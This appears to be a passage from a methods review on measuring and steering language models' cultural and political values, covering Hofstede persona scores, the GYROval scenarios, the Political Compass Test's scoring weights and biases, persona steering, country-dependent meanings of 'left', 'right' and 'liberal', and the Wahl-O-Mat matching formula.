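| GPT-4 | 0 | +19 | −37 | −24 | +22 | +35 |
| GPT-4o | −45 | +9 | −21 | −9 | −5 | +17 |
| GPT-4.1 | −83 | +35 | −16 | −31 | 0 | +37 |
| GPT-5 | −80 | +93 | +7 | −51 | +3 | +117 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +4 | +46 | −35 | 0 | −17 | +37 |
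| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −21 | +63 | −70 | −38 | −22 | +44 |

Every model made the American persona more individualistic and more indulgent than the Chinese one, as in Hofstede's published scores. Americans score higher on uncertainty avoidance too, but no model reproduced this. Five reversed the order, and DeepSeek-V3 showed no difference. The models also missed most of the large gap in long-term orientation.

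Luther and Brown list GPT-5 among the models that could not adapt to China, because it stayed 164 points away even with the Chinese persona in English. But GPT-5 responded strongly to the personas. Its distance from China may instead come from exaggerating the contrasts in power distance, individualism and indulgence and reversing the one in uncertainty avoidance. Abdulhai and colleagues suspected a similar caricature when GPT-3 played a conservative. A stronger prompt would probably make this kind of error worse.

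DeepSeek-V3's zero for uncertainty avoidance has a different cause. The model scored exactly 57.5 on that index in all six combinations of language and persona, probably because its 20 simulated respondents all gave the same answers in every combination.

Luther and Brown reworded some questions to ask about "the average person" because the models did not always answer questions about themselves. The scores therefore partly measure how a model describes Americans and Chinese people, so even a perfect set of differences would not show that the model had adopted anyone's values.

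### Stable rankings and unstable scores

A persona's effect is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores move for other reasons. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured that variation on two axes derived from Inglehart and Welzel's work. One runs from sacred to secular and the other from obedient to emancipative, which covers autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice.

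The study used 224 short scenarios instead of survey questions. Each scenario has two defensible courses of action. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and experts screened them. They cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, or judging what someone else did. A model's score on an axis is the proportion of its choices at the secular or emancipative end.

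Across 20 models and both axes, the average score was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent and 0.80 when it judged someone else, a difference of more than 20 per cent of the scale. Averages varied almost as much by theme, from 0.55 for science to 0.76 for family. A researcher who has a model judge someone else before steering and act as an agent afterwards could mistake the change of role for a change of values.

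Didenko and colleagues argue that the ranking of the models is more stable than their scores. They measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. For m rankings, the average correlation between any two of them is

ρ̄ = (mW − 1)/(m − 1)

Across the four roles, W was 0.74 on the emancipative axis and 0.51 on the secular one, where random rankings would average 0.25. The corresponding correlations, 0.65 and 0.35, are both well above chance, but 0.35 is low for a ranking that is supposed to be preserved. Even perfectly stable models would reach only about 0.80 and 0.56, because each role has its own scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, while gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th across roles on the secular axis.

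Language made less difference. Eleven models also answered a Russian translation, and their rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 on the emancipative axis and 0.79 on the secular one. Their scores moved by about 0.03 on average. In an earlier study based on Hofstede's dimensions, Didenko and others found that changing the language often mattered more than changing the model. They attribute the contrasting results mainly to the new scenarios, which give more context than the single questions they used before.

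Some of the stability could come from the layout of the test. A word-based check identified the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and it was option 2 in 129 of them. The main test never swapped the options. A model that tended to choose option 2 would look secular and emancipative in every role, theme and language, and its rank would stay stable because of that habit. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but they did not keep enough details to rule out a small one. They plan to repeat the test with the options swapped.

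The same problem affects their activation-steering experiment, which reversed 50 to 100 per cent of the choices in four open models. If most emancipative answers are option 2, the steering direction may partly push the model toward option 2 regardless of its content.

GYROval can't yet supply a country target. No people have answered its scenarios, and its scores are proportions of choices, whereas countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map have factor scores. Didenko and colleagues therefore don't place their models on the map.

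### Are the country scores comparable in the first place?

Hofstede built his original indices from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. Brendan McSweeney objected in 2002 that the staff of one company can't represent a nation. Hofstede's defence is that using a single company kept the employer and the occupations the same, leaving nationality as the main difference between the samples. This supports comparisons between countries, but an IBM score still doesn't describe a country's general population.

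Hofstede wrote his 2013 note in reply to two researchers who had made a similar mistake. Fischer and Al-Issa gave an earlier version of his questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the results differed from his scores for the Arab region, which came from IBM staff. He replied that the two sets of results weren't comparable, and that only similar scores would have been surprising. A language model resembles the IBM staff even less than the students did. The published country scores don't come from the VSM13 either. The older indices come from Hofstede's original questionnaire, and his co-author Michael Minkov calculated the scores for long-term orientation and indulgence from World Values Survey data. A study that sets a model's VSM13 answers against the published scores therefore compares answers from different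 respondents to different questions.

The World Values Survey has larger and more representative samples, but its questions may not measure the same thing in every country. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Sokolov, who found that Welzel's index of emancipative values isn't comparable across countries and cultural zones. Only the choice component, which covers matters such as abortion and divorce, was comparable. Alemán and Woods had raised similar doubts in 2016 about value indices built from the survey. Welzel and others reply that the usual tests of measurement invariance are too strict. If Sokolov is right, the distance between two countries' emancipative scores has the same weakness as the distance between national averages on Schwartz's questionnaire. A target limited to the choice items would be safer, though narrower.

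### Is a country the right target?

Hofstede's reply also shows that a score for a whole region can hide differences between its countries. His score for the Arab region combined answers from 141 IBM employees from seven countries. Among Fischer and Al-Issa's students, who all attended the same university, Syrians had the highest power distance and Egyptians the lowest. Li and colleagues trained one Arabic model for the whole Middle East and one Spanish model for Argentina, Mexico and other parts of Latin America, so neither can match all the countries it is supposed to represent.

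Grouping people by country does not solve the problem, because people within a country disagree too. In the invented example above, differences between countries account for only 40 per cent of the variation in each question, and differences between people in the same country account for the rest. Didenko and colleagues found signs of such a split in their earlier study. Two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, gave clearly individualist answers in some situations and clearly collectivist ones in others, so their average would have looked misleadingly moderate.

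The right target depends on what the model is for. If it simulates a national survey, it needs to reproduce the spread of answers and the correlations between them as well as the averages. If it advises one person, that person's values are a better target, as in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment. A country index is most useful for checking whether a model's answers change in the right direction, and by roughly the right amount, when the prompt names a different country.

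## Does the Political Compass Test give usable political axes?

Hofstede's formulas are public, so anyone can work out how far one changed answer moves a score. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001, has no published formula. Many researchers still use it to place language models on a political map and to check whether they have steered a model left or right.

The quiz has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two coordinates, an economic one from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social one from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

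Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Only a Little to the Left* that the Political Compass Test is not a scientific instrument. Its makers have documented little about how they developed the propositions or who they tested them on, so researchers have no human validation study to inspect. Some propositions are loaded, and others, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", have no obvious connection to politics.

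Researchers adopted the quiz quickly anyway. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had given it to language models by February 2024, the earliest from January 2023. The website does the scoring, and its map includes familiar politicians such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Fixed answers also make very large experiments practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 260 million answers. Whether a steered model that lands in the authoritarian-right corner will express authoritarian and right-wing views elsewhere depends on what the two axes measure.

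### What one changed answer is worth

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and recording the coordinates. Each coordinate turned out to be a simple sum:

coordinate = constant + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)

Here aᵢ is the answer to proposition i, and wᵢ(aᵢ) is the number of points this answer adds. They fitted the weights to 322 sets of answers and predicted the scores for the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

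No proposition counts towards both axes. The one about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies counts towards neither, and changing the answer to it on the website made no difference. All the others, including the one about astrology, affect a respondent's coordinates. An earlier reconstruction by another group divided the propositions slightly differently, with 17 on the economic axis and 45 on the social one.

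Suppose a steer changes three answers on each axis from one extreme to the other.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average movement per proposition, between extreme answers | 1.11 | 0.47 |
| Movement from three changed answers | 3.33 | 1.41 |
| Share of the axis's propositions changed | 17% | 7% |
| Standard deviation under random answering | 1.98 | 1.24 |

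Changing three economic answers moves the model 2.4 times as far on the economic axis as changing three social answers moves it on the social axis. If three of each change, the map shows a mainly economic shift, and the researcher would have to change about seven social answers to match the economic movement. The choice of propositions hardly matters, because even the three economic propositions with the lowest weights move the model further than the three social propositions with the highest weights.

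The weights are reasonable because they make both axes about 20 points long, so a given distance represents the same share of the questions on each axis. But a researcher who compares movements on the two axes, or combines them into a straight-line distance, needs to know that a point represents a different number of answers on each axis. The economic score is also more fragile, since one misread proposition can move it by as much as 1.38 points.

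### Political shifts without a political cause

A habit of agreeing or disagreeing also affects the two axes differently. On the economic axis, agreement counts towards the right on nine propositions and towards the left on the other nine, so the habit largely cancels out. The social propositions split 31 to 12, so the habit shifts the score. According to Debevc and colleagues, a model that always chooses "strongly disagree" gets 0.0 on the economic axis but lands 4.36 points from the centre on the social one.

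Debevc and colleagues saw something similar when they told models to accept each proposition's premise "without applying a safety filter". In English conversations, all 12 model variants moved towards the authoritarian end by 0.59 to 3.12 points, while their economic scores moved by less than a point. Agreement rose especially for propositions about racial superiority, the efficiency of one-party states and astrology. The models' authoritarian scores probably rose because the models had become more willing to agree with whatever they read.

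Röttger and colleagues found the opposite shift when they had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model write about the propositions instead of choosing an answer. On about a third of the propositions, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in its own writing, and no proposition changed the other way. Most of the economic changes were towards the right, and most of the social ones were towards the libertarian end. A general increase in disagreement could therefore look like a move towards free-market libertarianism.

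Even small changes to the question moved the scores. When Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral how it "perceives" a proposition instead of asking for its "perspective", its coordinates moved 2.9 points, from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). The steer in the example above reverses six answers and moves a model only 3.6 points. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout, so their quadrant was more reliable than their exact coordinates.

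Those models are now old, but Debevc and colleagues got more encouraging results with newer ones. They averaged over 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format for each condition. Changing the language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left the personas in the same order.

Averaging over prompts does not help when training moves the score for the wrong reason. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four small open models on eight datasets, one of political text and one of neutral text for each of four kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions. They collected 2,693 completed tests across different prompts and settings.

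Neutral text produced a significant shift in scores in 26 of 32 combinations of model, task and axis, and political text did so in 24. If the quiz detects political change, the political text should have shifted scores more often than the neutral text.

Political training may still have an effect. The two kinds of dataset differed in subject, and a collection of political texts need not favour one side. A count of significant shifts also leaves out their size. Kamal and colleagues add that people would not change their answers after reading mathematical formulae, but they tested only models. Even so, when someone steers a model by training, a shift on the map is hard to interpret without a second model given the same amount of training on neutral text.

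### Steering towards the corners

Bernardelle and colleagues steered models more directly. They had seven open models take the test as each of 200,000 invented people, then repeated it with "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" added to every description. The table shows the average change from each persona's result without the label.

| Model | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social |
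|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label worked on every model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the social shift equals moving about 15 answers from one extreme to the other, and the economic shift equals moving about four. A change of wording is unlikely to explain effects this large.

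The left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on the economic axis. It moved Qwen2.5 7B further right than the right-authoritarian label did. This is possibly because "libertarian" often means support for free markets in American politics, and a small model may respond more to that word than to "left". The labels name opposite corners of the map, so the experiment can't show whether a researcher can steer one axis without the other.

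Bernardelle and colleagues also grouped the personas by theme. History-related personas tended to answer further left and business-related ones further right, even without an added label. Most of the difference came from a few propositions, especially those about regulating companies and treating water and land as goods to sell. This fits an economic axis that measures attitudes to markets. But the quiz is widely available online, and the researchers can't rule out that the models learned its propositions, or typical patterns of answers to them, in training.

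Debevc and colleagues wrote personas for all four corners of the compass, so the two axes can be examined separately. They measured the share of a model's most probable answers that fell on the persona's side of each axis, which would be 50 per cent by chance. Across seven models, the authoritarian-left persona scored 74 per cent on the economic axis but only 48 per cent on the social one. The same models could give authoritarian answers when the persona was also right-wing. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, scored 81 per cent on the social axis with the authoritarian-right persona and 53 per cent with the authoritarian-left one.

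A search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04 per cent of the explanations, so refusals don't explain the failure. Gemma 3 27B rejected a proposition about racial superiority in one explanation by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity, and in another it rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. The quiz scores both answers as libertarian, but someone who wants a powerful socialist state could consistently give them too.

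Either the models played the role badly, or the social axis combines obedience to the state with racial pride and harsh punishment, both of which an authoritarian leftist may reject. Debevc and colleagues can't tell which, but answers from authoritarian leftists would help to decide. Until then, the social score is a poor target for a researcher who wants to change only a model's attitude to state power.

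The centre of the map is an even worse target. Gemma 3 1B scored close to it under every persona, but its answers pointed towards the persona's target half the time, as random answers would. A larger model can also reach the centre without becoming more balanced. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist, it mostly expressed the same leanings more mildly. The share of "strongly" answers fell from about 60 per cent to about 25, while the share pointing in the left-libertarian direction hardly changed on the social axis and fell only from 71 to 64 per cent on the economic one.

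### What agreement between political tests adds

Bernardelle and colleagues defend their use of the Political Compass Test by citing Rozado's *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024). Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre, so the leftward lean doesn't depend on the wording of one test. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis.

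The social axis has less support. The Political Spectrum Quiz also placed the models on the left, but they showed no significant lean on its own authoritarian-libertarian axis. The Nolan Test classified most of the models as centrists, while Eysenck's test placed them left of centre. Rozado chose only these two tests for their academic background and picked most of the tests from the top of Google's search results.

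Agreement among such similar tests is also limited evidence of validity. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it is closer to reliability, because all the tests have models choose from fixed answers to political questions. The tests can also share faults. When Kamal and colleagues repeated their experiment with the 8 Values test, one of Rozado's 11, training on neutral text shifted those scores too. The tests might agree that a model is left of centre but place the centre somewhere the public would not. Even if they agree about unsteered models, the same steer might still shift their scores by different amounts.

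Methods that don't use a questionnaire provide stronger support. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) combined three political tests with three analyses of what models write:

- whether their vocabulary was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in the US Congress
- whether their policy recommendations were left-wing, centrist or right-wing
- how positively they wrote about 290 public figures

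He checked the vocabulary measure on a million news articles, where it correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' political leanings. Chat models leaned left by every method. A language model did the rating for the second and third analyses, so its bias could have affected those results, but not the vocabulary measure.

The methods gave different results for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The political tests placed them near the centre, while the other methods found a mild leftward lean. Rozado suggests that base models often answer test questions incoherently, which would make their test scores another example of meaningless scores near the centre.

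He also included two models he had trained, one to be left-wing and the other right-wing. Each came out on the intended side on all four methods, although the right-wing model used Republican vocabulary only slightly more than Democratic vocabulary. This is good evidence that strong steering on the left–right dimension can carry over from questionnaires to ordinary writing. It doesn't show that a shift of a given number of points on the compass corresponds to a given change in the writing.

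### An alternative with documented questions

Faulborn and colleagues used the Political Compass propositions alongside political questions from the World Values Survey and European Values Study, whose development is well documented. They gave 11 models a total of 89 statements. GPT-4 reworded each statement and wrote a version with the opposite political meaning. The models mostly answered in free text, and a trained classifier judged whether each answer agreed with the statement.

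For the left-wing statements, let L be the proportion of answers that agree minus the proportion that disagree, and let R be the same for the right-wing statements. The score is then

bias = (R − L)/2

which runs from −1 for the left to +1 for the right. A model that agrees with 70 per cent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 per cent has an L of 0.5. If it agrees with 30 per cent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 per cent, R is −0.3 and the bias is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Unlike the compass's social axis, this score doesn't mistake general agreement for a political position.

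Both sets of questions placed the instruction-trained models mostly on the left and none clearly on the right. But on the survey questions, GPT-3.5 was much less left-wing than on the compass propositions, and two Mistral models were less left-wing on cultural issues. Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the compass exaggerates the bias of some models. The two sets also ranked the models somewhat differently, with a Kendall's τ of 0.71 on economic issues and 0.60 on cultural ones. If there were no ties among the 11 models, the two sets ordered 8 of the 55 pairs of models differently on economic issues and 11 on cultural ones.

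Calling one result an exaggeration assumes that the other is right, but the survey questions may be milder. Two of the researchers labeled the statements left-wing or right-wing. They agreed fairly well, but such labels may not apply in other countries. The documentation supports the original questions, but the new score built from them still needs its own validation. The models are also old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

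The opposite versions of the statements are probably the most useful part for steering. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, and also that the government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, but a person could hold both views. If a steered model agrees more with a statement and also with its direct opposite, steering has made it more likely to agree in general without moving it left or right.

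## Do left, right, liberal and conservative name the same target in every country?

Faulborn and colleagues had to decide which statements count as left-wing before they could score a model. A persona prompt such as "answer as a conservative" instead leaves the model to infer what a conservative thinks about each question, which depends on the country. The table lists some of what the main conservative parties of the United States, Poland and Japan did in government between 2013 and 2023.

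| | United States (Republicans) | Poland (Law and Justice) | Japan (Liberal Democrats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits | Cut taxes on companies and incomes | Introduced a tax on banks and a monthly child benefit | Raised the consumption tax twice |
| Trade | Put tariffs on steel and on Chinese goods | Banned grain imports from Ukraine | Helped save a Pacific trade agreement after the United States left it |
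| Religion | Appointed judges who later helped end the federal right to abortion | Backed a near-total ban on abortion, in line with Catholic teaching | A prime minister visited a disputed Shinto shrine to the war dead |
| Immigration | Extended the wall on the Mexican border | Refused to take in refugees under an EU scheme | Created new visas for foreign workers |

Governments compromise, so these policies don't show exactly what conservative voters want. Still, a model that answers every question like an American Republican would misrepresent Polish conservatives on welfare and Japanese ones on trade and foreign workers.

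The American conservative position has also changed. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) note in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which opposed trade agreements and promised to leave Social Security and Medicare alone, was to the left of the Republican norm on economics. A model trained on several decades of text could defend either free trade or tariffs as the conservative view.

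### "Liberal" changes sides

The word "liberal" refers to different politics in different countries. Japan's conservatives call themselves Liberal Democrats. In the United States, a liberal is someone on the left, who usually wants higher taxes on the rich and more public spending. In much of Europe, liberal parties want lower taxes and less regulation, which puts them on the economic right. In *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?*, Bauer, Barberá and colleagues studied what Germans associate with the word "right". One group of answers consisted of party names, including the Christian Democrats and the FDP, Germany's liberal party.

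Moving the label "liberal" between the United States and Germany reverses its economic coordinate but leaves its cultural one roughly the same, because liberals in both countries tend to agree about matters such as gay marriage.

European liberal parties can be on the right or the centre-left. In the Netherlands, the VVD is on the right, while Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, describe D66 as social-liberal and group it with the progressive centre-left.

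The reference sample can introduce the same confusion. Mellacher notes in *Predicting voter ideology* that surveys usually ask people to place themselves between left and right, but in the United States often between liberal and conservative. A researcher who combines the two kinds of data has to treat "liberal" as another word for "left", which is reasonable for American respondents but wrong for an FDP voter's views on tax.

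### Do cultural and economic views come as a package?

A single label is a precise target only if people who hold some of the views it covers usually hold the rest. Malka and colleagues tested this with World Values Survey answers from 325,802 people in 99 countries, collected between 1989 and 2014. They measured cultural conservatism by views on sexual morality (abortion and homosexuality), immigration and women's role in the workforce. They measured economic conservatism by views on social welfare and on private ownership of business. They then correlated each cultural measure with each economic measure within each country, which gave six pairs. The table gives the range across the six pairs.

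| Countries | Average correlation | Share with a significant positive correlation | Share with a significant negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.01 to −0.06 | 7–21% | 34–58% |
| Post-communist | −0.03 to −0.12 | 0–7% | 52–84% |
| Others | 0.00 to −0.03 | 10–28% | 23–46% |

Cultural conservatives were more often slightly to the left on economics than to the right, especially in post-communist countries, so cultural conservatism does not typically come with right-wing economic views.

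The correlations are small, partly because the survey measures are short. The two questions on social welfare correlated with each other at only 0.22 on average, and the two on sexual morality at 0.41. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), turns these figures into reliabilities of about 0.36 and 0.58. The average correlation between the two measures in post-communist countries was −0.088, and correcting it for unreliability gives

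−0.088 / √(0.36 × 0.58) ≈ −0.19

This assumes that the questions were as reliable there as elsewhere. If a researcher knows that a person in one of these countries is one standard deviation to the right on sexual morality, the best guess about that person's views on welfare shifts to the left by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Malka and colleagues suggest that people who want security and order look for them both in traditional rules and in a state that protects their income. They tested this with items from a short version of Schwartz's value survey, counting tradition, security and conformity positively and self-direction and stimulation negatively. People with high scores were further right on every cultural measure and further left on every economic one, after adjusting for age, sex, education and income. If models followed the same pattern, steering one towards Schwartz's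 conservation values would push its economic answers left, while steering it towards "right-wing" would presumably push them right.

The pattern is stronger in post-communist countries, possibly because the established order there was economically egalitarian. Someone who values stability may therefore still favor both a large state and traditional morals.

The usual package of views appeared mainly among politically engaged people in developed, less traditional countries, and it was weak even among them. They may learn from parties and the media which views are supposed to go together. People who write about politics online are probably also more engaged than average, so a model may have learned the package from its training text as if most people held it.

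According to research that Malka and colleagues cite, many voters in Western Europe combine traditional cultural views with left-wing economic ones, but hardly any party represents them. A model's training data will therefore contain few manifestos with both. This could help explain why the authoritarian-left persona in Debevc and colleagues' study produced left-wing economic answers but failed on the social axis.

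There is also evidence that the package is more stable within the West. In *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2020) report that people's policy views correlate across domains in very similar ways throughout the Western world. They attribute part of this pattern to moral universalism, the extent to which people are as generous and trusting towards strangers as towards those close to them. In their surveys, the gap between left and right on redistribution also depends strongly on who benefits. Even "supports redistribution" can therefore be too vague a target, because a voter may want generous benefits for fellow citizens but oppose giving them to immigrants.

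### What people understand by left and right

The labels "left" and "right" do not seem to stand for the same values everywhere, which may limit their use as targets. Piurko, Schwartz and Davidov (2012), in *Basic personal values and the meaning of left-right political orientations*, compared people's values with their self-placement in representative samples from 20 countries. In the countries without a communist past, people who gave more weight to universalism and benevolence tended to place themselves on the left, and those who favored conformity and tradition tended to place themselves on the right. In the post-communist countries, values explained little of where people placed themselves.

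*Political Conservatism and Left–Right Orientation in 28 Eastern and Western European Countries* separates conservatism into resistance to change and acceptance of inequality. It uses two survey rounds, with 46,103 and 50,601 respondents, covering 15 Western and 13 formerly communist countries. Both aspects were associated with right-wing orientation in the Western countries, but in the formerly communist countries the association was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A researcher who steers a model "to the right" for a formerly communist country therefore can't assume that the model should become more accepting of inequality.

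Bauer and colleagues analyzed a 2008 survey in which 3,469 people in Germany placed themselves on a ten-point scale and then said what they associated with "left" and "right". The researchers used a statistical method to sort the answers into four groups for each word. For "left", the groups were parties, ideologies such as communism, values such as equality, and policy aims such as redistribution. For "right", they were parties, National Socialism, present-day extremists and xenophobia.

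Three of the four groups of associations with "right" concern extremism or hostility to foreigners. A German prompt that tells a model to answer as someone on the right could produce the answers of a mainstream Christian Democrat or those of a neo-Nazi, and both would match what some Germans understand by the word. The associations also varied with respondents' education and political position, and between East and West Germany, so naming the country would not completely fix the meaning.

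The meanings of "left" and "right" may differ only modestly between countries with similar political systems. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* tested the left–right scale in nine European countries by having all respondents place the same short descriptions on it. If people in one country place a description further right than people in another, they are using the scale differently. These differences were relatively small between Western European countries when "left" and "right" referred to policies. A label is therefore more likely to keep its meaning between two Western European countries than between Western Europe and Poland.

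### How experts avoid a single label

In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate European parties on separate dimensions. Chen and colleagues describe its economic left–right axis as covering redistribution and the state's role in the economy. A second axis, GAL–TAN, covers immigration, civil liberties and cultural values, and runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist.

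A party that combines generous benefits with traditional morals scores as left-wing on the first axis and traditional on the second. On a single scale, the two would cancel out and the party would look moderate. The Political Compass also has two axes, but it adds up answers to a fixed set of propositions, whereas in the expert survey, specialists set the coordinates by judging what a party stands for.

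GAL–TAN still combines several issues into one score, so a politician who supports gay marriage and wants much less immigration would get a middling score, as would someone with moderate views on both. *Policy ideology in European mass publics, 1981–2016* measures social conservatism and immigration conservatism separately, along with economic views. In validation tests, its measures did as well as or better than left–right self-placement. Malka and colleagues' results also support separating immigration from other cultural issues, because opposition to immigration was the cultural attitude most often linked to left-wing economics.

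### What language models do with the labels

Expert surveys and manifesto data hardly cover the Middle East and North Africa. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, used nine language models in June 2026 to rate 80 parties from the region on 16 axes from −10 to +10. The models rated the parties without adopting their positions, so the study shows how models interpret labels, which is only the first step in following a persona prompt.

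Each axis has a short label at each end and a written definition. Gara instructs the models to follow the definition whenever their intuition about the labels conflicts with it. The social axis, for example, runs from "authority" to "libertarian", but its definition covers only personal and moral freedom, not security policy, nationalism or economics. A hawkish nationalist party can therefore count as libertarian if it is permissive about private life.

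To measure the effect of the definitions, Gara first had two of the models, Gemini and Grok, rate parties from the labels alone. Adding the definitions moved 376 ratings by an average of 1.8 points, and 19 per cent of them by three points or more. On the liberal democracy axis, one model had rated the Israeli party Likud +4 because it takes part in elections. The rating fell to −3 with the definition, which also covers how a party uses power.

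The definitions also brought the models slightly closer together, though most of the disagreement remained. The average gap between Gemini and Grok fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points, and a larger comparison with eight models showed a drop from 2.43 to 2.12. Part of the 1.8-point shift could be ordinary variation between runs, which the comparison does not separate from the effect of the definitions.

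Ratings can differ even when the definitions are fairly clear, because the same term can refer to different things. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew the Syrian government and then took its place. On the axis for attitudes to the regime, five models rated the group −9 or −10 and four rated it between +7 and +8. Their accounts of the facts agreed, but some used "the regime" to mean the old order and others used it to mean the new one. "Conservative" is ambiguous in the same way wherever the political system has recently changed, because a conservative might want to restore the old order or protect the new one.

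Even a well-defined axis can measure different things in different countries. Gara points out that alignment with the West is a matter of basic strategy for an Israeli party and a contested ideological choice for an Arab one. Agreement between models also does not show that their ratings are accurate, and no independent human raters have checked them yet. When one model rated parties from cited documents instead of from memory, its scores moved by an average of 3.7 points on the 117 ratings available for comparison, which is more than the typical difference between models.

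A direct test of a label would keep it fixed while changing the country or the language. Debevc and colleagues changed the language, and their personas usually stayed in the same order. This is useful for someone who wants the same position in every language, but the models may have applied one meaning of each label everywhere, which would be a problem for someone who wants the model to sound like local conservatives.

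Luther and Brown varied the country but used no political label. Bernardelle and colleagues compared labels without systematically varying the country. A researcher could easily combine the two designs by telling a model to answer as a conservative from the United States, Poland or Japan and comparing its answers, issue by issue, with those of people in that country who call themselves conservative.

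### Three ways to state a political target

| Target | Example | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Answer as a conservative." | It is short and shows what the model associates with the word. | The model chooses the country, the period and the package of views. |
| Label with a country | "Answer as a Polish conservative in 2026." | It allows for local combinations of views, and survey data can supply a comparison. | The result depends on how well the model knows the country, and it may be a stereotype. |
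| Separate positions | "You want higher child benefits, strict abortion laws and less immigration." | The researcher can check each position and use the same list in several countries. | The researcher has to choose the issues, and the prompt may come close to repeating the test. |

Adding a country to the prompt helps most when the local package of political positions differs from the American one. But Malka and colleagues' correlations describe how views vary among people within each country, and a country label alone doesn't capture that variation. Polish conservatives can disagree with each other about welfare, so a model that always gives the same answer will represent only some of them. The prompt should also include the year, because positions change, as Republican trade policy has.

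Positions on separate issues are usually the best target for steering, because success on one issue can't mask failure on another, but they need careful wording. "Lower taxes" is a different demand in Sweden, where taxes take a much larger share of national income, than in the United States. A target that gives a tax rate or names a specific policy avoids this ambiguity but may apply to only one country. A welfare target should also state who receives the benefits, since Enke and colleagues found that this changes where the left and right stand.

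A label such as "conservative" is the better choice when the researcher wants to know how the model interprets the word. It then makes sense to score economic, cultural and immigration answers separately, because a combined score could rate a model as successfully conservative even if it gives an American Republican's answers in every country.

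## How are models placed among parties and voters?

Political parties state their positions on separate issues when they take part in a voting advice application, a website that compares voters' and parties' answers on policy statements. A researcher who wants to steer a model towards the German Greens can look up the party's answers instead of guessing what a Green voter thinks. Votes in parliament provide a similar record, with thousands of decisions instead of a few dozen. Researchers have used both to place models among real parties and politicians, but the result depends on how they turn the answers into a position.

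### The Wahl-O-Mat formula

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has published a voting advice application called the Wahl-O-Mat before every major election since 2002. Each edition has 38 statements, which parties and users answer with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". The official formula, in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), gives a party 2 points if its answer matches the user's, 1 point if only one of them is neutral and 0 if they take opposite sides. Users can double a statement's weight, making it worth 4, 2 or 0 points, or skip it, which removes it from the calculation. The match is the party's points as a percentage of the maximum. In bpb's example, the user skips two statements and doubles seven, so the maximum is 36 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 86 points.

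This shorter example uses invented statements, parties and answers from a model.

| Statement | Model | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | Agree | Agree (2) | Agree (2) | Disagree (0) |
| Set a speed limit on motorways | Agree | Agree (2) | Neutral (1) | Disagree (0) |
| Increase military spending | Disagree | Agree (0) | Disagree (2) | Neutral (1) |
| Let shops open on Sundays | Agree | Agree (2) | Neutral (1) | Agree (2) |
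| Lower the voting age to 16 | Agree | Agree (2) | Neutral (1) | Disagree (0) |
| **Match** | | 8/10 = 80% | 7/10 = 70% | 3/10 = 30% |
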